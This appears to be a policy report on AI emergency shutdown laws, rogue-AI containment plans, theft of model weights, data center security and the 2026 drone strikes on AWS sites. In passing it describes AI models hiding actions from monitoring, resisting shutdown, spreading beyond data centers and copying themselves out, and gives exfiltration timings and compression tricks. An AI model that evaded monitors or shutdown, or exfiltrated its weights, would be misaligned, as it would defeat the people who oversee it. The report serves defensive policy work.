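The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such an incident could be interference with a shutdown, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

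The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and tell users how the order affected them. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Officials would then have to verify the shutdown, for example by visiting the site. The bill does not specify when a model may restart.

Fines for disobeying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day:

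$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model could therefore lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The bill partly solves this problem by letting the Attorney General ask a court to order the company to comply.

Representatives Lieu and Moran complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and say their kill switch bill deals with the problems in that case (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). But the bill's emergency power probably would not have applied in June, because a jailbreak that has caused no serious harm is not a covered incident.

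#### The British amendment

In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an addition to a British cybersecurity bill, with support from members of several parties. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of AI systems in it, during an AI emergency with a catastrophic risk.

The amendment would have required data center operators to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and rehearse a shutdown. If they failed to comply, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems. Operators could have asked the High Court for relief, including compensation. The amendment also set conditions for restarting, which the American bill did not. An operator would first have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another.

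The power applied only if an AI system already available to many people in Britain, or to essential services, had contributed to the emergency, so it might not have covered a dangerous model still in training.

The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16 without adding the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected them on September 11, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*).

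The British government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available or others developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also considers a switch for one country unworkable without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. These are good arguments against relying on a national switch but weaker arguments against having one, since it could help if a dangerous system were running in a British data center and the developer refused to stop it.

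On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would allow inspection and testing of AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers still opposed a power to shut AI down.

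#### The European and South Korean laws

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation of the model has raised serious concerns. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply with these requests.

Like the Act's other rules for these models, Article 93 applies wherever the chips are. But it concerns the model's availability on the European market, so a developer might be able to comply by cutting off European customers while a data center in Finland kept serving the same model to people in Brazil. The procedure could also be too slow for an emergency, since the Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

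The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure. Organizations that use these systems must suspend them when they have reason to think the systems pose a serious risk. Perez criticizes these provisions for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

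In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown of an AI service to prevent urgent harm to people's lives or health. The company must comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse. Perez notes that the provision applies only when an agency makes a request. An operator that noticed a problem first would have to rely on its contract or persuade an agency to act.

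### One model in six regions

Suppose an American developer serves a model from six cloud regions in four countries.

| Region | Host state | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | United States | American cloud company |
| C | Norway | The same American company |
| D | Malaysia | The same American company |
| E | Malaysia | Malaysian company |
| F | United Arab Emirates | Emirati company |

Each region has the same number of chips and normally uses 60% of its capacity. The total demand is therefore:

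6 × 0.6 = 3.6 regions' worth of capacity

If the developer cooperates, its engineers can stop all six copies from one office within minutes. The US government would only need to persuade or order the developer to stop them. Norway might find this harder, because the developer could offer to block Norwegian users instead and leave the model running for everyone else. Either government would also want the developer to check for backup copies and for copies that cloud companies run for their own customers.

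If the developer refuses to shut down the model, governments have to act through the data center operators or at the buildings themselves. The table assumes that each government has a suitable domestic law and that the developer's software moves users to the remaining regions.

| Who acts | Regions closed | Share of demand the remaining regions can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | C | 100% |
| Malaysia | D and E | 100% |
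| United States, through its cloud company | A, B, C and D | 56% |
| United States and Malaysia | A, B, C, D and E | 28% |
| All four countries | All six | 0% |

Malaysia could close two data centers without stopping the service, even for people in Malaysia. The other four regions would run at 90% of capacity, so users might notice only slower answers. Malaysia would also have to block connections to the foreign regions to stop its residents from using the model.

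The US government could close four regions through the operator, including one each in Norway and Malaysia. To close the other two, it would have to get help from Malaysia and the UAE or threaten the operators' future chip supplies. It could also seek a court order against the developer. An American developer is unlikely to refuse for long, because its executives and bank accounts are probably in the United States.

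Closing the regions one after another would give the developer time to copy the weights to a new site, which can take less than an hour, and restart the model if enough chips were available there. The four governments would therefore need to act at nearly the same time.

If a thief copies the weights and runs them on rented machines in a fifth country, the developer can shut down all six of its own regions without affecting the stolen copy. Only the people who control those machines, or the government of that country, can easily stop it.

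They would have to find it first. Five servers with eight H100s each would have enough memory for one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, they would use:

40 × 1.25 = 50 kilowatts

The machines running a stolen copy of a model might draw 50 kilowatts, which is 0.25% of the power of a 20-megawatt data center and far too little to notice in a satellite image. Investigators would have to rely on internet addresses, the operator's customer records or an informant. If the host state protected the thief, investigators might find the machines and still have no lawful way to turn them off. A developer also gives up control of the copies when it publishes a model's weights.

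### Plans for a loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines what governments should do if an AI system operates outside human control. The study, written for RAND, an American research organization, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

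Somani and colleagues recommend that developers agree in advance on when to escalate a problem, prepare rapid containment measures and hold regular exercises. They also want governments to track computing resources and improve coordination between countries. RAND tested how officials might respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents by having participants play senior US national security officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

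Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that shutting down AI systems is technically fairly simple if the systems have not spread beyond data centers. They rated controls at data centers as technologically ready but gave controls on consumer computers their lowest rating. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal machines, since even finding all the copies might be impossible.

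To slow such a spread, Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online banks and freelance work platforms verify that their customers are real people. They also suggest concentrating AI chips in a few secure, registered data centers. This would make the chips easier to find and turn off, but it would also give the host states more power over everyone who used them.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a system that had spread around the world. One option was to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. To cover a tenth of the world's land would take:

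15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding can reduce the pulse's strength tenfold, and many large data centers probably have similar protection. The explosions could also cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet by disconnecting major links or disrupting the systems that direct its traffic. This would severely disrupt essential services, and it probably wouldn't work fully because the internet has many alternative routes. A third option was to release specialized AI programs to hinder or destroy the rogue system, but such programs are speculative and might get out of control themselves. Vermeer concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable.

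These results do not apply to the six regions in the example, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. They do show that shutting down a system becomes much harder once it has spread beyond known sites. If a government hesitates to close a few data centers and the system spreads, its only remaining options may be far more destructive.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Gruetzemacher (2026), recommends different responses to accidents and to systems that actively undermine human control. For accidents, such as AI agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise, operators could install automatic circuit breakers like those that pause trading on stock exchanges. For a system that resists human control, officials would need a planned series of steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks, data centers and, in the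 worst case, power grids.

Under this plan, officials would first contain the system, then remove the threat, and then restore service. If they turned the machines back on too early, a dormant copy could start the incident again. This risk would be greater across borders, because one country under pressure from its businesses might reconnect its data centers while others were still searching theirs. An emergency plan for the six regions would therefore need contacts at the developer, all three operators and all four governments, and an agreement on who could approve a restart.

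## Theft of model weights and the people with access

A developer can't shut down a copy of its model that a thief controls. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone leaked the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta had given its model's weights to approved researchers, and the French company Mistral had given its model's weights to an early customer. The leaks came from these outsiders, so the location of the developers' own data centers made no difference.

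### How much each kind of theft depends on the site

RAND interviewed 32 experts and studied past attacks to compile a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. How each method works gives a good idea of how much location matters, though RAND did not sort the methods by location.

| Route | Methods on RAND's list | Dependence on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion and other remote attacks | 20 | Little |
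| Tampering by suppliers | 3 | Some |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | Much |
| Physical entry and hardware tampering | 7 | Much |
| Bribed, coerced or planted staff | 5 | Much |
| Legal compulsion by the host state | Not a separate item | Entirely |

More than half of the methods, including the use of stolen passwords, work remotely. The think tank Atlantic Council (2026) concludes that a data center's location does not determine how vulnerable it is to badly configured access controls, outdated software or compromised suppliers.

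The number of methods doesn't show how often thieves use them. RAND cites a count of more than 20,000 data breaches in the United States, almost 12% of which had some physical element. That suggests most thieves work remotely, but the count covers all kinds of data. A government trying to steal a leading model might put in far more effort than an ordinary criminal.

A data center's location only partly determines who supplies it. American technology companies buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), so a data center in Texas may contain much the same hardware as one in Malaysia. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government use export licenses, among other tools, to discourage data centers from buying such components from China. Local contractors still do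 much of the wiring and maintenance.

Whether intruders can get into a data center depends on the guards and police at the site. RAND warns that encrypting stored data is not enough to stop an intruder, who can leave a device that captures passwords or keys when staff next use the machine. Sometimes the intruders are the authorities, as on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

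A host state can also order the operator to let its officials in or hand over a copy of the weights, and may forbid the operator from telling the developer. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign government steals the weights in secret. It notes that companies will have a much harder time protecting them in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. The operator's home state may also be able to demand the weights, but only through the company.

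A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and there may be many. Developers save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out. Some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to the FAR.AI talk *Security*, and a data center's defenses don't protect those copies.

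### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that most later work on this subject uses. The scale defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings |
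| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption during computation, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

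RAND claimed only that a system "could plausibly" stop most of these operations, even at SL5. It concluded that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim that a data center meets SL4 or SL5 therefore relies heavily on judgment, since nobody outside those states can fully test it.

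Several groups have since tried to turn the scale into detailed requirements. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, published a first draft for the top level, SL5, titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues). It describes the attacker as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

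For a workshop on AI data center security, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scheduled talks on that draft, an SL3 standard from RAND and a government framework. NIST has also published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to later work. The omitted areas differ most between countries, so the analysis is of limited use for choosing between a site in Malaysia and one in Texas.

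RAND has extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, and identified 44 ways to attack them. These ideas are harder to contain than weights because many employees know them, and an engineer who leaves for a rival takes that knowledge along no matter where the chips are.

### Data centers designed for secure inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for data centers that would run finished models at SL5, and argues that companies could build them now with proven technologies. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 conclusion, but the design is for a much narrower purpose than running an ordinary AI service. The design relies on three main techniques.

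Partitioning divides the system into compartments with as few connections between them as possible. For example, the machines that receive users' requests can be separate from those that hold the weights, so a hacker who takes over the machines receiving requests still can't read the weights.

Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction. In a common type, one end has a light source and the other has only a detector, so no software error can make the link run backward. A model has to receive requests and return answers, so it needs at least one path in each direction. Engineers can give each path its own checks.

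Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design follows certain rules for every input the proof's assumptions allow, whereas ordinary testing tries only a limited number of inputs. RAND's design applies formal verification to the protocols that carry data between compartments. Keeping those protocols small makes the proofs manageable.

These data centers are less flexible because connections are limited, the software is fixed and few people can get near the machines. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and wants developers and governments to start on detailed designs and prototypes. The security claims therefore still need testing in a working facility.

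The techniques would protect against foreign hackers whatever country the data center is in. They would protect less against the host state, which could keep its own engineers in the building for months.

| Feature | Against a remote hacker | Against a hostile host state |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Keeps an intruder away from the weights | Weak, because technicians could connect the compartments |
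| One-way links | Block the reverse path | Weak, because technicians could add another cable |
| Formal verification | Removes certain design errors | The proof still holds, but only for equipment that matches the design |
| Fixed software | Makes malicious updates harder | Holds only while the chips reject unauthorized code |
| Restricted entry | Not relevant | Fails when police or soldiers enter |

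A developer could better protect its weights by keeping the decryption keys in another country and sending them only when the machines start. Soldiers who seized the servers while they were switched off would then have encrypted data and no key. But a running model needs its weights in usable form, so the chips would have to protect them from the people holding the machines. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to detect tampering and suggest that the chips could respond by erasing sensitive data.

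### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so developers can defend against theft by limiting how much data leaves a data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the data center's network. Developers can also limit the speed of outgoing data, which makes the theft slow enough for someone to notice.

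One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 10 megabits per second, it takes a thousand times as long, or about nine days. The table also includes Kimi K3, which is 2.8 terabytes.

| Data to steal | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| Kimi K3 at one byte per weight | 37 minutes | 26 days |
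| Kimi K3 compressed to one bit per weight | 5 minutes | 3 days |

Compression is a serious weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that thieves could probably compress weights to about one bit each, partly because they could retrain the model afterward to repair the damage. A developer that sets its limit based on the uncompressed size could therefore have an eighth of the time it expects.

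A limit also has to leave room for real users. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, the piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. A link of 10 megabits per second carries 1.25 million bytes per second:

1,250,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 310,000 tokens per second

If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the link can serve about 6,000 people at once. A service with 600,000 simultaneous users would need about one gigabit per second, and at that rate a terabyte of data could leave in just over two hours. Compressing the answers would allow a lower bandwidth limit, since text compresses much better than weights.

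This arithmetic helps explain why some of RAND's experts thought the method was extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both could be right about different data centers. A model that only a company's own researchers use can run behind a very tight limit, but a popular chatbot that also produces video can't. Anthropic already limits outbound traffic, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which also recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request.

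The times in the table are the same in Malaysia, Norway and Texas, but who controls the limit depends on the site. If the developer runs the data center, its own staff can install the equipment and watch the traffic. In a rented building, the operator's technicians may be able to bypass the equipment with a second cable, and the host state may be able to order them to do so. The developer could remotely check the reported traffic, but its meter would not measure traffic on the second cable.

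*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a speed limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place the weights are stored. If a developer keeps copies in six regions and limits only five, a thief can steal the weights from the sixth. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. The SL5 draft requires companies to use encrypted physical media to move large amounts of data from protected areas, so the people who handle those media are especially important to security.

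### Vetting, coercion and two-person rules

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. That ratio is uncertain because American data centers do not have to report physical intrusions and rarely do.

Vetting is the usual first defense. The SL5 draft sorts employees into five tiers according to their access to weights and critical systems. Everyone completes a detailed disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The company also interviews employees in the top two tiers and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

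A private company can't search intelligence files, however, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough against the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need government help or new legal powers.

Vetting staff is often harder abroad. An American developer may be unable to confirm a Malaysian technician's work history or debts, and many European countries restrict what employers can ask. The Malaysian government could check its own citizens much more thoroughly, but that would do little to reassure a developer worried about that government. Vetting is not necessarily better in the United States. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project, although operators of federal systems must follow stricter rules.

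A government can put pressure on employees who were honest when they were vetted. The host state can threaten local employees with arrest, or threaten their relatives. It can also threaten to revoke foreign employees' right to live in the country. In the UAE, where most residents are foreigners, a technician's right to stay usually depends on a permit that the government can cancel. A technician who refuses to cooperate may have to leave with their whole family.

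Coercion can also cross borders. An engineer in Seattle may have parents in a country whose security services are willing to threaten them. Moving the chips to Texas would not protect that engineer. Hiring only citizens would not solve the problem either, since citizens also have relatives abroad, debts and grievances. A company can reduce the danger by giving employees a safe way to report threats and by making sure that no single person can hand over the weights.

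A developer can limit each person's access to the weights partly by splitting duties. The technician who replaces a faulty server doesn't need the decryption keys, and the person who manages the keys doesn't need to enter the building. One engineer can write a program that uses the weights while another approves it. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should be authorized to access the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

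A two-person rule goes further by requiring two people to approve or carry out a sensitive action together. Suppose that 50 people can each copy the weights, and that each has a 0.1% chance in a given year of turning thief or giving in to pressure. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a theft requires two people with access, the chance that at least two are compromised in the same year is about 0.12%. Requiring two people makes theft roughly 40 times less likely in this example, even if every compromised pair manages to work together.

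That result assumes that each person decides independently. But a host state can pressure everyone on the night shift at once, so the rule is much stronger if the second person is in another country. For example, a technician in Johor could need approval from a key holder in Oslo, whom the Malaysian police can't arrest. The key holder could still be deceived about what the technician was doing, so cameras and automatic records would remain useful.

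The SL5 draft requires at least two top-tier employees to be present whenever anyone is in the most protected areas. Everyone else, including suppliers' repair staff, needs a constant escort. The draft also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data center as a kind of insider, though it does not yet have measures specific to them.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

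Administrators may be a greater risk than technicians, because one administrator's account can control thousands of machines. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that if an attacker takes over the management systems, the damage can spread across a whole cluster. Administrators may work abroad even when a government has strict rules about who handles its data.

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required people handling its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe a task, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system.

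The escorts often lacked the expertise to recognize a harmful command. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one of them told ProPublica. A former Microsoft engineer said an escort would not know if a program with a harmless name did something malicious. The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supported military operations.

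Microsoft replied that its foreign workers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, and that it had described the arrangement to the government. Several former officials said they had never heard of the arrangement. A former Microsoft vice president who helped develop it said that safeguards such as audit logs kept the remaining risk minimal. Logs can help investigators after a theft, but they may not stop a command that an escort has already entered. ProPublica showed that the arrangement was risky, but did not report that anyone had stolen data through it.

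Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work that July. The Pentagon later banned its technology suppliers from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Microsoft's engineers in India and the European Union had also worked on the Pentagon's cloud. The Pentagon had earlier said that it might still allow escorted foreign engineers, depending in part on their country of origin.

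Sending every command through an escort met the two-person rule in form, but it gave little protection when only one of the two people understood the command. An AI developer could have the same problem with a data center in Texas. Guards there might stop every intruder while an engineer overseas sent commands to the machines that held the weights. To control this risk, a developer would need to know where the operator's administrators work, what each can do alone and whether the people who approve their commands can judge them.

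### Encryption while the model is running

Companies have long encrypted stored data and data traveling over networks. Computation is harder to protect, because ordinary chips have to decrypt data before they can work on it. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data inside a protected part of the hardware:

1. The chip proves its identity and software to the developer through remote attestation.
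2. The developer checks the proof and, if everything is correct, sends the key for the weights.
3. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there.
4. The chip encrypts any data that leaves the protected area.

An administrator with every password still can't read what is inside (Federal News Network, 2026). This reduces the risk from stolen credentials and from administrators like the engineers in the Microsoft case, provided they can't change the approved software. It also lets a developer rent machines from a company it doesn't fully trust.

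In a 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between using the technique to protect customers' requests and answers and using it to protect the model's weights. A data center could do the first without the second, so a promise of "confidential" AI does not necessarily mean that the weights are safe from the operator.

In the cloud service that the security company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, describes, everyone still has to trust the chip maker, the approved software and the hardware's resistance to tampering. If the approved software has a flaw that lets it send out the weights, the attestation will correctly confirm that the flawed software is running. Irregular describes the service as one in which no party needs to trust another with its confidential information, which is too strong as a general description.

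The hardware's resistance to tampering matters most at a foreign site. Researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some versions of confidential computing. Chip makers say their products are not meant to withstand such attacks and that customers should control who can reach the machines. Thiergart and colleagues confirm that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Confidential computing therefore protects well against an operator's remote administrators, but much less well against a host state with a laboratory and plenty of time.

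The protection also varies between chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, parts of it depend on a separate processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, who want AI chips to enforce the protection themselves. Large developers often use chips from several companies, and Jang concludes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them.

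RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not yet ready to protect model weights. VentureBeat reports that in a more recent industry survey, 18% of organizations used it in production and another 57% were running pilots. The survey covered organizations in general, and an industry group that promotes the technology helped produce it, so it is weak evidence of how many AI developers protect their weights this way.

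### A secure site in Norway and a careless one in Texas

Suppose an American developer can put the same model in a data center in Norway or one in Texas. An experienced American cloud company runs the Norwegian data center, with vetted staff, a two-person rule, confidential computing and an outbound limit of 10 megabits per second. The Texan one is run by a new company that doesn't check its contractors' backgrounds, shares administrator passwords and has an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. The Atlantic Council warns that some newer AI cloud companies may lack the mature security operations of established ones, and that a chip shortage may lead customers to accept this.

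| Attempted theft of a terabyte of weights | Norway | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign hacker steals one password | Needs a second approval, then at least nine days | About 13 minutes |
| A technician takes a bribe | Needs an accomplice, and the weights are encrypted | May be able to copy them alone |
| A supplier delivers altered equipment | Inspectors have a chance of finding it | Probably goes unnoticed |
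| The host government demands the weights | Norway could enter the building | The United States could enter the building |

The Norwegian site is clearly safer against the first three. Whether it is safer against the last depends on which government the developer fears. An American developer might prefer to be subject only to American demands, while a French developer renting the same machines might worry more about the United States than about Norway.

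Suppose the well-secured site is in a country whose government wants the weights and regularly coerces companies. The site would still be better protected against criminals and foreign hackers, but the host government could replace the guards, pressure the staff and study the running machines. The careless site in Texas would not necessarily be safer from that government, whose hackers could steal a password and copy the weights remotely. The government might even prefer hacking, since openly seizing an American company's machines would cause a diplomatic crisis.

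The developer's best choice may be to use neither site for its most valuable model. Brookings suggests asking which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. A developer could send an older model abroad and keep its newest weights and training checkpoints at home until it had a site with both strong security and a host government it trusted. It could also withhold the weights from a careless operator in its own country. No American export license would require this, because the chips would never leave the United States.

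## War damage, host-government pressure and the dispute over building abroad

An army may only want to stop a data center from working, whereas a thief needs a usable copy of a model. Drones and missiles have to reach the building, so location matters much more for an air attack than for hacking. A host government can also put pressure on a data center by withholding permits, power or visas.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

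In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1 Iranian drones struck two of Amazon's AWS data centers in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. In status notices copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing app Careem reported disruptions.

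The UAE region lost two of its three availability zones, the groups of data centers that are supposed to back each other up. The Bahrain region at first lost one. AWS expected repairs there to take at least a day, but by April 1 MongoDB customers' databases in Bahrain had stopped working, and nobody could move them or back them up, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On April 30 Amazon said recovery in the UAE would take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In July Iran said it had hit Amazon's main Bahraini site again, this time with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

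On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had run normally in early March. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

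*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the Bahrain strike aimed to find out how such data centers helped Iran's enemies with military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected that work. An Air Force contractor said the more sensitive military workloads stay in facilities that only the US government uses, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

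Iran's stated reasons concern the operator and its customers, but whether Iran could act on them depended on the site's location. A locally owned data center nearby might have been a less attractive target, and an AWS data center in Norway would have been much harder to reach.

### Why backup within the region failed

AWS's zones have separate buildings, power and cooling, but the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can travel between them quickly, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*. This design works well against fires and equipment failures, which rarely affect two zones at once. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance per year of a long outage, and that the outages are independent. The chance that at least two zones have one in the same year is:

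3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If war also has a 1% chance per year of disabling two zones together, the total risk rises to about 1%, more than 30 times as high. Adding a fourth zone near the same city would hardly reduce that risk.

On the morning of March 2, AWS told customers in Bahrain to use the region's other zones, which would work only if the damage stayed in one zone. That evening it suggested that they also back up their data outside the region. Customers who moved to another Bahraini zone had only a few weeks to move again before the whole region failed. Even a backup in a neighboring country might not have helped, since a company in the UAE that kept its only backup in Bahrain could have lost both copies.

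AWS said most customers restored their services in other regions. Some couldn't legally do so because data residency rules, which often apply to banks, hospitals and government agencies, required them to keep data inside the country. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that these customers had to wait while the local data centers were down, and expects that governments may eventually amend such rules to allow foreign backups.

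### What war damage means for AI safety

There is no public evidence that anyone stole a model or lost control of one because of the strikes, so the last column of the table is inferred from what happened to ordinary cloud customers.

| Affected | Observed in the Gulf | Inferred risk for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | AWS's monitoring service had more errors and outages | A developer might not notice a model misbehaving |
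| Control | AWS's management console was unreliable, and some customers couldn't change their databases | A developer might be unable to stop a model that was still running |
| Records | AWS permanently lost data stored only at damaged sites | Logs of an earlier incident could disappear |
| Workloads | AWS urged customers to move quickly | Engineers might copy weights to less secure machines |
| Hardware | Repairs required safety checks and coordination with local authorities | Someone could take disks or chips from a poorly guarded building |

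The loss of control could be especially serious. On March 26 MongoDB warned that customers could not modify their databases in Bahrain, which "may be unable to process normal operations". The wording suggests that some databases still worked even though their owners couldn't change them. If an AI model were in that condition, its developer could still cut off users as long as the system that checks their accounts ran somewhere else.

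It may also take time to learn that an attack caused an outage. AWS's notices about Bahrain described a power problem for about 18 hours before they mentioned drones. During that time, a developer relying on the notices would not have known whether to prepare for a short repair, a police raid or a war.

Moving a model in a hurry can weaken its protection against theft. Engineers trying to save the only copy of a new model would have to lift any tight limit on outbound data, when monitoring might not be working. A developer can avoid this by keeping an encrypted copy in a distant region and regularly sending new training checkpoints there. It could then abandon the damaged site and withhold the decryption keys from anyone who took the disks.

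Damaged buildings also make it harder to keep track of chips. A dishonest owner could report that chips had burned and then sell them. Inspectors would have to search the wreckage for serial numbers, perhaps while the fighting continued.

### Protecting a data center from air attack

Data centers have fences, guards and cameras to stop intruders on the ground, but their cooling units, generators and transformers often stand in the open. An attacker who destroys enough of the cooling can shut down the chips without hitting them.

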